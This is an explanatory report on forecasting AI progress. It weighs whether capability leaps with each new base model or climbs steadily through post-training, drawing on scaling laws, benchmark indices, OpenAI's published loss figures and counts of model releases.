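# Leaps from new base models and steady gains from further training: forecasting the pace of AI progress

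## What does it mean to say that AI progress comes in leaps?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable ones and release new versions several times a year. Anyone planning for 2027 or 2029 needs an idea of how fast these systems will improve, and also of whether they will improve steadily or in leaps, which people in the field disagree about.

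One account holds that AI capability leaps each time a laboratory trains a new base model, the broadly trained network its products are built on, and that this happens roughly every nine to twelve months. Between leaps, the laboratory trains the same base model further, and those gains may come even faster. A competing account holds that progress is a steady climb made up of many small improvements, with no leaps. A forecaster needs to know when the next base model is due if most progress comes from leaps, but that date hardly matters if progress is steady.

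### How laboratories make a model

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The training program then changes them over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the network better at predicting the next token. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a training budget, but that recent commercial systems use hundreds to thousands. Developers spend more on training because it makes the finished model more efficient to run. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions or use tools.

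Mid-training is a shorter continuation of pretraining on newer or selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *ReMiT* (2026) describes two changes during this phase. The data shift from general web text to a better mixture, rich in code, science and reasoning, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, falls quickly towards zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts as abilities that developers strengthen this way. Mid-training also makes base models harder to count, because it can give an old one recent knowledge without a new pretraining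 run.

Post-training is all the training after that. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a test. The training then reinforces whatever led to success. According to *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's safety document for the model of that name, the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

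Some people use "post-training" more broadly. In the Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes the newsletter, counts everything after the bulk of pretraining as post-training, including mid-training. So when someone credits post-training with a gain, part of that gain may come from a mid-training refresh.

After training, a developer or customer can often get a better answer from the same model by letting it reason for longer. This uses more inference compute, the computation a finished model does to answer, but doesn't change any of the model's parameters.

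### Why version numbers mislead

An AI company can change any one of these stages and sell the result under a new name, and it rarely discloses which releases share a base model, and so belong to the same lineage. A statement about lineage therefore needs a label. It is "disclosed" if the company made it, "reported" if a journalist or a named outsider did, and "inferred" if someone deduced it from prices, behaviour or the knowledge cutoff (the date at which a model's training data end).

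GPT-5.5's base model was new despite the half-step in its name, and was the first complete retraining since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (reported). That would mean that GPT-5 had an old base model despite its whole number. The podcast CoRecursive quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, referring to GPT-5.5 by its code name: "I think of Spud as a new base, a new pre-train."

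People disagree about which releases were new base models. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, Nesov infers from changes in price and knowledge cutoff that GPT-5.2 was already a new and probably bigger base model. He thinks GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, which kept that cutoff, came from further training of the same base model. If he is right, an increase of 0.1 in the version number has only sometimes meant a new base model.

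A model with a new name can also have an old base. OpenAI's o1, which began the period of long reasoning in September 2024, has the same base as GPT-4o, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert cites in Interconnects' *Crafting a good reasoning model* (reported). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) (reported). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not tie names to base models either. He said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 had come from post-training (disclosed). He said of the stronger base models to follow, in the interview that Interconnects quotes, "perhaps that will be the Claude 4 series, perhaps not".

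Counting releases doesn't show how often new base models arrive either. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, attributes part of the recent speedup in releases to laboratories shipping smaller updates instead of saving everything for an annual flagship. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, give 51 days as the average gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases since the arrival of capable agents. At that pace, five to seven releases fit into nine to twelve months. If a laboratory trains one new base model in that time, most of its releases must be built on an older one.

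### Four claims in one account

The leap account is really four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. New base models bring leaps: capability rises by clearly more when a laboratory first releases a model on a new base than it does from one ordinary release to the next.
2. New base models arrive every nine to twelve months.
3. Specialisation improves faster between leaps: month for month, further training on an existing base adds more than the leaps add on average.
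4. Both patterns will persist, at least through 2029.

New base models could arrive on schedule without users noticing any improvement. Leaps could be real but have another cause, such as a new training method. The first three claims could all hold for 2024 to 2026 but be a poor guide to 2029, because money, chips or data may run short.

"Specialisation" can also be broad or narrow. Broad specialisation targets general reasoning and tool use, which should raise results in many fields at once, while narrow specialisation targets one field or task. GPT-6 Cyber is a narrow case. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI restricts it to approved security customers. We can't tell from that result whether the model improved at law or medicine.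 Some narrow products don't aim at higher capability. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Microsoft and Cloudflare launched models that only pick from fixed options, and that Microsoft claims its own runs 35 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

Broad and narrow improvement can be hard to tell apart in practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, but this is a weak test because the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. Still, some improvement that looks broad may be narrow improvement in the fields that most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) cover.

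### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built it on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known results:

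score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. If the benchmark has a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%. Two models' capabilities can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models link the tests together.

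These are the raw units of the method. Epoch AI rescales them for the public index, so a raw unit and an ECI point are different sizes. Neither scale has a natural zero, so only differences between models are meaningful. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was 1.05 raw units in their fit, as a yardstick. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and several did worse on one that involves images. The scores in the same study are for models at particular reasoning-effort settings, such as "GPT-5-high", so comparing across settings can make extra inference compute look like a better model.

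METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take more or less than an hour, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

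Time horizons grow multiplicatively with capability. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, each additional 0.1 raw unit of capability goes with a horizon about 45% longer. On a chart in hours, a rise from eight hours to sixteen looks eight times as large as a rise from one to two, though both are one doubling. A logarithmic scale is therefore better for identifying leaps in time horizons, because every doubling covers the same distance on it.

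### The staircase and the ramp

A simple formula puts the two accounts on the same footing. Let C(t) be a laboratory's best score at time t, on a scale such as the ECI:

C(t) = B_k + g × (t − t_k)

Here B_k is the score of base model k at its first release, t_k is that release date, and g is the monthly gain afterwards. The formula holds until the next base model appears, when k goes up by one and the count of months restarts. The leap is the new model's first score minus the old model's score just before the new release.

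As an illustration, suppose that two laboratories each start from a score of 100 with a newly released base model. One makes a 6-point leap every 10 months and gains 0.7 points a month in between. The other makes no leaps and gains 1.3 points a month.

| Month | With leaps | Without leaps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 103.5 | 106.5 | 3 |
| 10, just before the leap | 107 | 113 | 6 |
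| 10, just after the leap | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| 15 | 116.5 | 119.5 | 3 |
| 20, just after the leap | 126 | 126 | 0 |

Both laboratories gain 13 points every 10 months, or an average of 15.6 a year, so you can't tell from the yearly rate alone which kind of laboratory produced it. The average monthly rate is the steady monthly gain, g, plus the size of the leap divided by the number of months between leaps. Many combinations give 1.3 points a month, including a steady gain of 1 point a month with a 3-point leap every 10 months.

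The laboratory with leaps gains 14.4 points over 12 months if the period contains one leap and 20.4 if it contains two. An observer who did not know about the base models might mistake the difference for a slowdown or an acceleration.

In the setting with leaps, the ramp contributes 0.7 points a month and the leaps contribute 0.6. Claim 3 is therefore true there by a small margin, even though the leaps would attract more attention.

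Even the ramp has steps in real data, because scores change only when a model comes out. With a release every 51 days, the laboratory without leaps would still gain about 2 points each time. The laboratory with leaps would gain a little over 1 point at most releases and about 7 points at about every sixth. To count as evidence for leaps, steps must therefore be clearly larger than the ordinary ones and coincide with new base models.

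### Who holds which view

Nesov comes closest to the full account, since he thinks in terms of roughly annual pretraining efforts and ever larger models, but he expects their growth to slow. He estimates very roughly that the largest practical models grew tenfold between 2025 and 2026, and that the next two tenfold increases will take two years and then four. He also thinks that OpenAI deliberately makes the leaps less visible by releasing each new base model with only a little RLVR and adding more in later versions. This would lower B_k and raise g in the formula, so a large advance in pretraining could show up as only a small improvement between releases.

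SemiAnalysis also sees steps, but much longer ones. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic), each a "step-function increase in model utility". These steps don't correspond to changes of base model, since the reasoning era began with o1, which Patel thinks reused the base of GPT-4o.

Lambert thinks the base model matters mainly for what laboratories can do with it afterwards. He compares this to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, and the best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. He adds that larger base models let post-training move faster, so in effect g rises with each new base. Part of an advance in pretraining would then appear some months after the release, as faster gains from post-training.

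Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, comes closest to the view that AI progresses without leaps. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he argues that progress is piecemeal, with researchers improving a model at a given task by finding or generating data for that domain and cleaning it, or by building simulated environments in which the model practises a narrow set of skills. He allows that a breakthrough could change this, but he expects rapid progress even without one. He therefore disagrees with the leap account more about whether progress is steady than about how fast it is.

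## Why would a new base model bring a leap?

Many of the improvements Ng describes can be added to a model within weeks, but to pretrain one base model, a laboratory has to commit thousands of chips to a single run for months. How much better that model is than the last one depends largely on compute, the total number of calculations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### What ten times more compute buys

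The standard measure of success in pretraining is the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We do the same for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

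Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in compute: each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a version with a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

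N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D. If a developer raises N and D together, the part of the loss above 1.69 shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15).

The first row below is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their formula. The other rows show what the formula gives for ten and a hundred times the compute.

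| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor, but less than 4% of the total loss. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rises only from 14.4% to 15.5%. This gain compounds over a passage, so the larger model gives a typical 100-token text more than a thousand times the probability that the smaller one does.

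The constants are only approximate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data read off one of the original charts and got a floor of 1.82. But the regularity is well established. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Under this formula, if a laboratory could enlarge its model a little every week, the loss would fall smoothly, without leaps.

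### Why a smooth law gives uneven progress

Laboratories choose a model's number of parameters before the training run starts. They can train the network further afterwards, as they do in mid-training, but they can't easily make it bigger.

An existing base model also can't take full advantage of later discoveries about how to pretrain. In *AI progress is about to speed up*, an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI estimates that, at the high end, these discoveries double training efficiency every five months. At that rate, 17 months of research has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, and a laboratory that starts a new run ten months after the last one could get four times as much effective compute from the same chips. Users get much of the benefit of those months of research all at once, with the next base model.

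The supply of chips also grows in steps. According to leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis and cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says that the newer H100 is about three times as good. He estimates that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would take some 800,000 H100s for months, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, and he thinks that tying up around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

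Building a larger cluster takes time and a lot of money. Chips last for years but a training run takes months, so Epoch AI estimates that the cluster often costs ten times as much as the run. At that ratio, a $300 million run needs $3 billion of hardware. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took four months to bring 100,000 H100 chips online, which was unusually fast. Laboratories without their own data centres also have to persuade a cloud company to pay for one.

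Laboratories have a reason to delay a large training run even when the chips are available, because methods keep improving and the same compute will produce a better model next year than it does today. Epoch AI argues that it is often better to use compute for experiments, serving customers and training smaller models until the old base has fallen far enough behind to justify a large run. Several of the conditions for a large run, such as access to hardware, change for all the laboratories at about the same time, so their large runs tend to happen close together.

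None of this fixes the interval at nine to twelve months, and more frequent base models should mean smaller leaps. You calculates that a hundredfold larger model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Every three years might be feasible, but would still require an ambitious fivefold increase each year. At that pace, a laboratory that trains a new base model every ten months has about four times as much compute for each one as for the last. If its methods also become four times as efficient, the new model has the equivalent of 16 times the compute, and its loss above the floor is about a third lower. That would be a substantial leap, but it requires fast growth in both chips and efficiency. With the increase in compute alone, the loss above the floor falls by less than a fifth.

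### How server memory limits the base model

A laboratory also has to be able to run the model it trains. All the parameters have to fit in the memory of chips that can exchange data quickly. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. This reduces computation but doesn't reduce memory much, since the next token may need different parameters.

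A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes. The developer would have to spread the model over several servers, and the connections between servers are slower than those inside one. Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 system links 72 chips in one rack and has about 13 terabytes, which leaves room for a much larger model and for the working memory each conversation needs.

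The same limit applies to post-training. RLVR requires many attempts at each task, so a model that is slow and expensive to serve is also slow and expensive to post-train. A lab may be able to pretrain a very large base model years before it can turn that model into a competitive product. When better servers arrive, the lab can move up a whole size class.

Nesov, an outside analyst, bases much of his timeline on hardware, using his own estimates rather than company figures. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were the first models to use substantially more pretraining than GPT-4 to gain capability. Earlier models, in his view, had used advances in pretraining to cut costs. He puts the two models' compute at perhaps 8 to 15 times GPT-4's and believes they reflect the clusters of 2024. If so, new clusters took a year or more to show up in a product. He expects Google's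 TPUv7 and Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems to make giant mixture-of-experts models practical. He also expects models of 2028 to 2030 to use perhaps 900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

### A forecast that tested the argument

Epoch AI used this reasoning to make a forecast in its early 2025 essay. It said that every leading model then available except xAI's Grok 3 had used about as much compute as GPT-4 or less. It expected the next generation to be trained on about 100,000 H100s, using around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and to have perhaps ten times as many parameters as GPT-4o. These models would at first cost two to three times as much per token and produce text at about half the speed. Epoch AI expected their performance to improve by at least as much as it had from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

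Grok 3 was the only model of that generation Epoch AI could examine, and the evidence from it was mixed. It was far better than Grok 2, which had used 10 to 15 times less compute, but only somewhat better than the best models from other companies, which had also used far less. Epoch AI concluded that xAI's methods were less efficient, and that the fair test of scale is to compare models from the same laboratory. Epoch AI acknowledges that this test is also imperfect, because some of Grok 3's improvement came from xAI catching up on methods.

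OpenAI did not follow the forecast. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to widespread disappointment. According to Transformer, You believes that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. At the time, post-training offered a cheaper way to improve. xAI kept scaling, and Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

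If Nesov is right about Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, models of roughly the expected scale arrived by the end of the year, but from other companies. In that case, Epoch AI was about right on compute but wrong to expect the whole industry to spend its new chips on pretraining. Forecasters can use the supply of chips to predict when a larger base model will become possible, but a laboratory may find a better use for those chips.

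### How smooth loss can turn into sudden ability

Users don't see the loss. They see whether a model can do their task, and this can change abruptly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made this idea prominent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

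Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the choice of metric. A strict arithmetic test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

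Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. An improvement of nine percentage points in the reliability of each step therefore takes the model from failing most of these tasks to completing most of them.

That makes the jump more predictable, but it is just as real for the user. Someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is nearly right, so the all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters commercially.

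Later work has partly revived the idea of thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at the same loss and found that they did about equally well on the tasks tested. On some tasks, models performed no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under metrics that give partial credit. OpenAI has also had some success forecasting task performance, predicting GPT-4's results on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Predicting which new ability will appear at which loss is harder.

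A model can go from 95% to 99% per step through RLVR or better tools as well as through a new base model, and users would notice the same jump. A measure such as the ECI, which allows for the S-shaped curve of each benchmark, is therefore a better way to check whether new base models bring leaps than a single test that models suddenly pass.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Until late 2026, outsiders had little data on the loss of leading commercial models. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured it on internal code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and later training mainly as a way to draw it out.

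The probabilities in this table follow from the loss values he gives in the text.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (model not named) | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | about 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

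These values aren't comparable with those in the Chinchilla example, because code is more predictable than general text. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about one year at the later rate but would have taken almost seven at the earlier one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI automating the work, although AI has contributed to the design of the newest models.

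Two straight lines can show that the pace changed, but seeing whether the loss fell evenly or in steps within each period requires looking at individual models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Improvement resumes with GPT-5.3 and continues to GPT-6.2. The loss therefore fell unevenly, as the mechanism implies, but the long flat stretch is a problem for the leap account because OpenAI's products improved greatly in those years. Those gains came largely from reasoning and other post-training, so large gains don't require a better base model.

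It is also unclear how much of the later gain in ability the lower loss explains. Thezvi points out that almost everything about these models improves over time, so loss and mathematical skill would improve together even if one did not cause the other. Pachocki concedes that the measure leaves out the benefit of long reasoning entirely. Raschka considers the figures good evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that plot, we can't tell how much of the fall in loss comes from larger runs and how much from better methods.

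The floor is unknown too, and it strongly affects how much compute a given improvement takes. As a rough illustration, suppose the exponent of 0.15 from the Chinchilla example also holds for OpenAI's code. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take the equivalent of about 7 times more compute if the floor is 0.3, about 21 times more if it is 0.5, and about 82 times more if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow as models approach the floor, while each small reduction in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, a future leap in ability might appear on the loss chart as only a modest drop.

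The measurements may also be flawed. Thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

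### A common measure for all laboratories

Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure and agree on limits based on it and other measurements. They would commit not to go below a given loss until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not name a first limit or a date, and researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy.

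Base models from different laboratories are hard to compare because the laboratories use different data and tokenizers. Microsoft avoided this problem once by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokenizer. It reported a result of 0.819, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, placed in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For wider use, Suleyman, as quoted by thezvi, suggested bits per byte. This measures the loss per unit of text instead of per token.

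Published losses would also help forecasters establish which releases have a new base model. The losses of OpenAI's models already complicate the competing accounts. Nesov inferred that GPT-5.2 had a new and probably larger base model, but its loss is close to GPT-4's, which is evidence against that unless the tokenizer hides the difference. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.5 was the first full retraining since GPT-4.5, but thezvi sees the improvement begin two versions earlier, with GPT-5.3. OpenAI may have trained another base model that nobody reported, or it may have added more code to the mid-training of an old one, which would lower the loss on a test made of code. On thezvi's reading, GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, so an entirely new base model does not necessarily predict text better than the best earlier one.

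## How often does a new base model appear?

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that Anthropic and Google haven't published loss figures that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's. To count these companies' base models, outsiders have to rely on release dates, prices and each model's knowledge. Releases are easier to count, although the total still depends on what you include.

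### Counting every major release

Segreto counted 67 flagship text and reasoning releases by seven companies between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. He left out image and video models and counted models launched on the same day once. For the two leading companies he found these average gaps, in days:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

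Google's gap, by contrast, widened in 2026. For 2023, Segreto gives only the average gap across all the companies, 38 days. That average had fallen to 8 days by the first half of 2026, but much of the drop came from new companies starting to release models.

The average gap between OpenAI's major releases depends on which releases count as major. In the timeline of *GPT 6* (2026), Alan D. Thompson, who tracks AI models, lists four in the first half of 2026, from GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI announced on 26 June and released on 9 July. The average gap is 47 days, measured up to the announcement of GPT-5.6. Counting one more release in the same period, such as the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, lowers it to Segreto's figure of 35 days.

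The same problem appears if we continue the count to November. OpenAI's release page confirms Thompson's dates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (3 September). It also lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That makes nine launch days since 5 February, 36 days apart on average. Without the three launches that brought only cheaper versions of GPT-6, the average is 57 days. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts every variant and reaches 14 models, or one every 22 days.

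Amar Ujala also counts 12 models from Anthropic and 11 from Google between January and 18 November, or about one a month each. Six of Google's 11 are versions of Flash, its line of fast and cheap models. Four others belong to the Gemini 4 series and arrived within six weeks. TecAdmin (2026) gives the dates for that busy period, apart from GPT-6.1 Terra's, which comes from OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Release | Laboratory |
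|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

The three laboratories launched nine models in five weeks. They can't have pretrained a new large base model for each one, so most of the nine probably share a base with another model or with an earlier release.

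### How outsiders recognise a shared base

The knowledge cutoff is the easiest clue to check, because laboratories usually publish it. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all have a cutoff of 31 August 2025, which suggests that they share a base. GPT-5.1's cutoff is eleven months earlier and GPT-5.5's is three months later. But a laboratory can move an old base's cutoff by mid-training it on newer text, and could also train a new base on old data. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, but TecAdmin lists their cutoffs as 18 May and 1 June 2026 respectively. They may have different base models, or OpenAI may have refreshed one base twice.

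Recall of dated events gives more detailed evidence of whether models share a base. Outsiders have asked OpenAI's models when various people died and plotted the share of correct answers by month of death. Accuracy usually declines over many months before the cutoff, probably because the training data contain less text about recent deaths. Models with the same base should have similar curves, with peaks and dips in the same places. Nesov takes the curves as strong evidence that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from one pretraining run, and thinks the last three may also share a mid-training refresh.

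This test can mislead too. Some models refuse to answer when they are unsure and others guess, which changes the curve even when the base model is the same. A model may also have information about an event and still get the question wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has called events from 2026 fictional because its answers assumed an earlier date.

A new tokenizer usually means a new base model, because a network learns during pretraining to work with a particular set of tokens. Developers can spot the change when the same text comes out as a different number of tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to thezvi, which supports the view that GPT-4o had a new base. An unchanged tokenizer doesn't show that the base is old, though. Microsoft pretrained MAI-2 itself but used OpenAI's tokenizer.

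A higher price may mean a larger model, which costs more to run. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, $14 for GPT-5.2, $15 for GPT-5.4 and $30 for GPT-5.5. The small increase for GPT-5.4 may reflect its ability to accept more than twice as much text at once as GPT-5.2. Companies also change prices for commercial reasons. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon on 1 December, when an introductory offer ends, without changing the models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces a 20% price cut for the newer Astra, which is weak evidence about its size.

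Larger models also tend to respond more slowly, but better chips and software can hide the difference, so speed alone may not reveal a new base model. GPT-5.5 was probably the clearest change of base in the GPT-5 series, yet Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports that it matched GPT-5.4's response speed, according to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's sequence

The table lists the candidates for OpenAI's largest base models since GPT-4. It leaves out smaller models, such as the gpt-oss models of August 2025, which may have their own bases. The dates are from Thompson's timeline.

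| First release | Model | Months since the previous base | Evidence for a new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | Disclosed, in OpenAI's technical report |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 14.0 | Reported by SemiAnalysis; the new tokenizer supports it |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 9.5 | Reported by The Next Web |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | Inferred by Nesov, and disputed |
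| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4.4 (13.8 without GPT-5.2) | Disclosed by Brockman |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 4.4 | Inferred |

GPT-6 Astra probably belongs in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests a new base model but doesn't confirm one. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, but that could include post-training. The price, $50 per million output tokens compared with $30 for GPT-5.5, also suggests a larger model. Before the release, researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer.

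The published losses also hint that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have different bases. OpenAI said in August 2026 that an internal version of Astra had produced the company's new mathematical results, and Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's post on perplexity that such results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Microsoft's Suleyman put the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base in the same range as 0.819. If Pachocki meant Astra, the gap would be surprisingly large for two models with the same base. But he didn't name the model, and he may have meant a later one.

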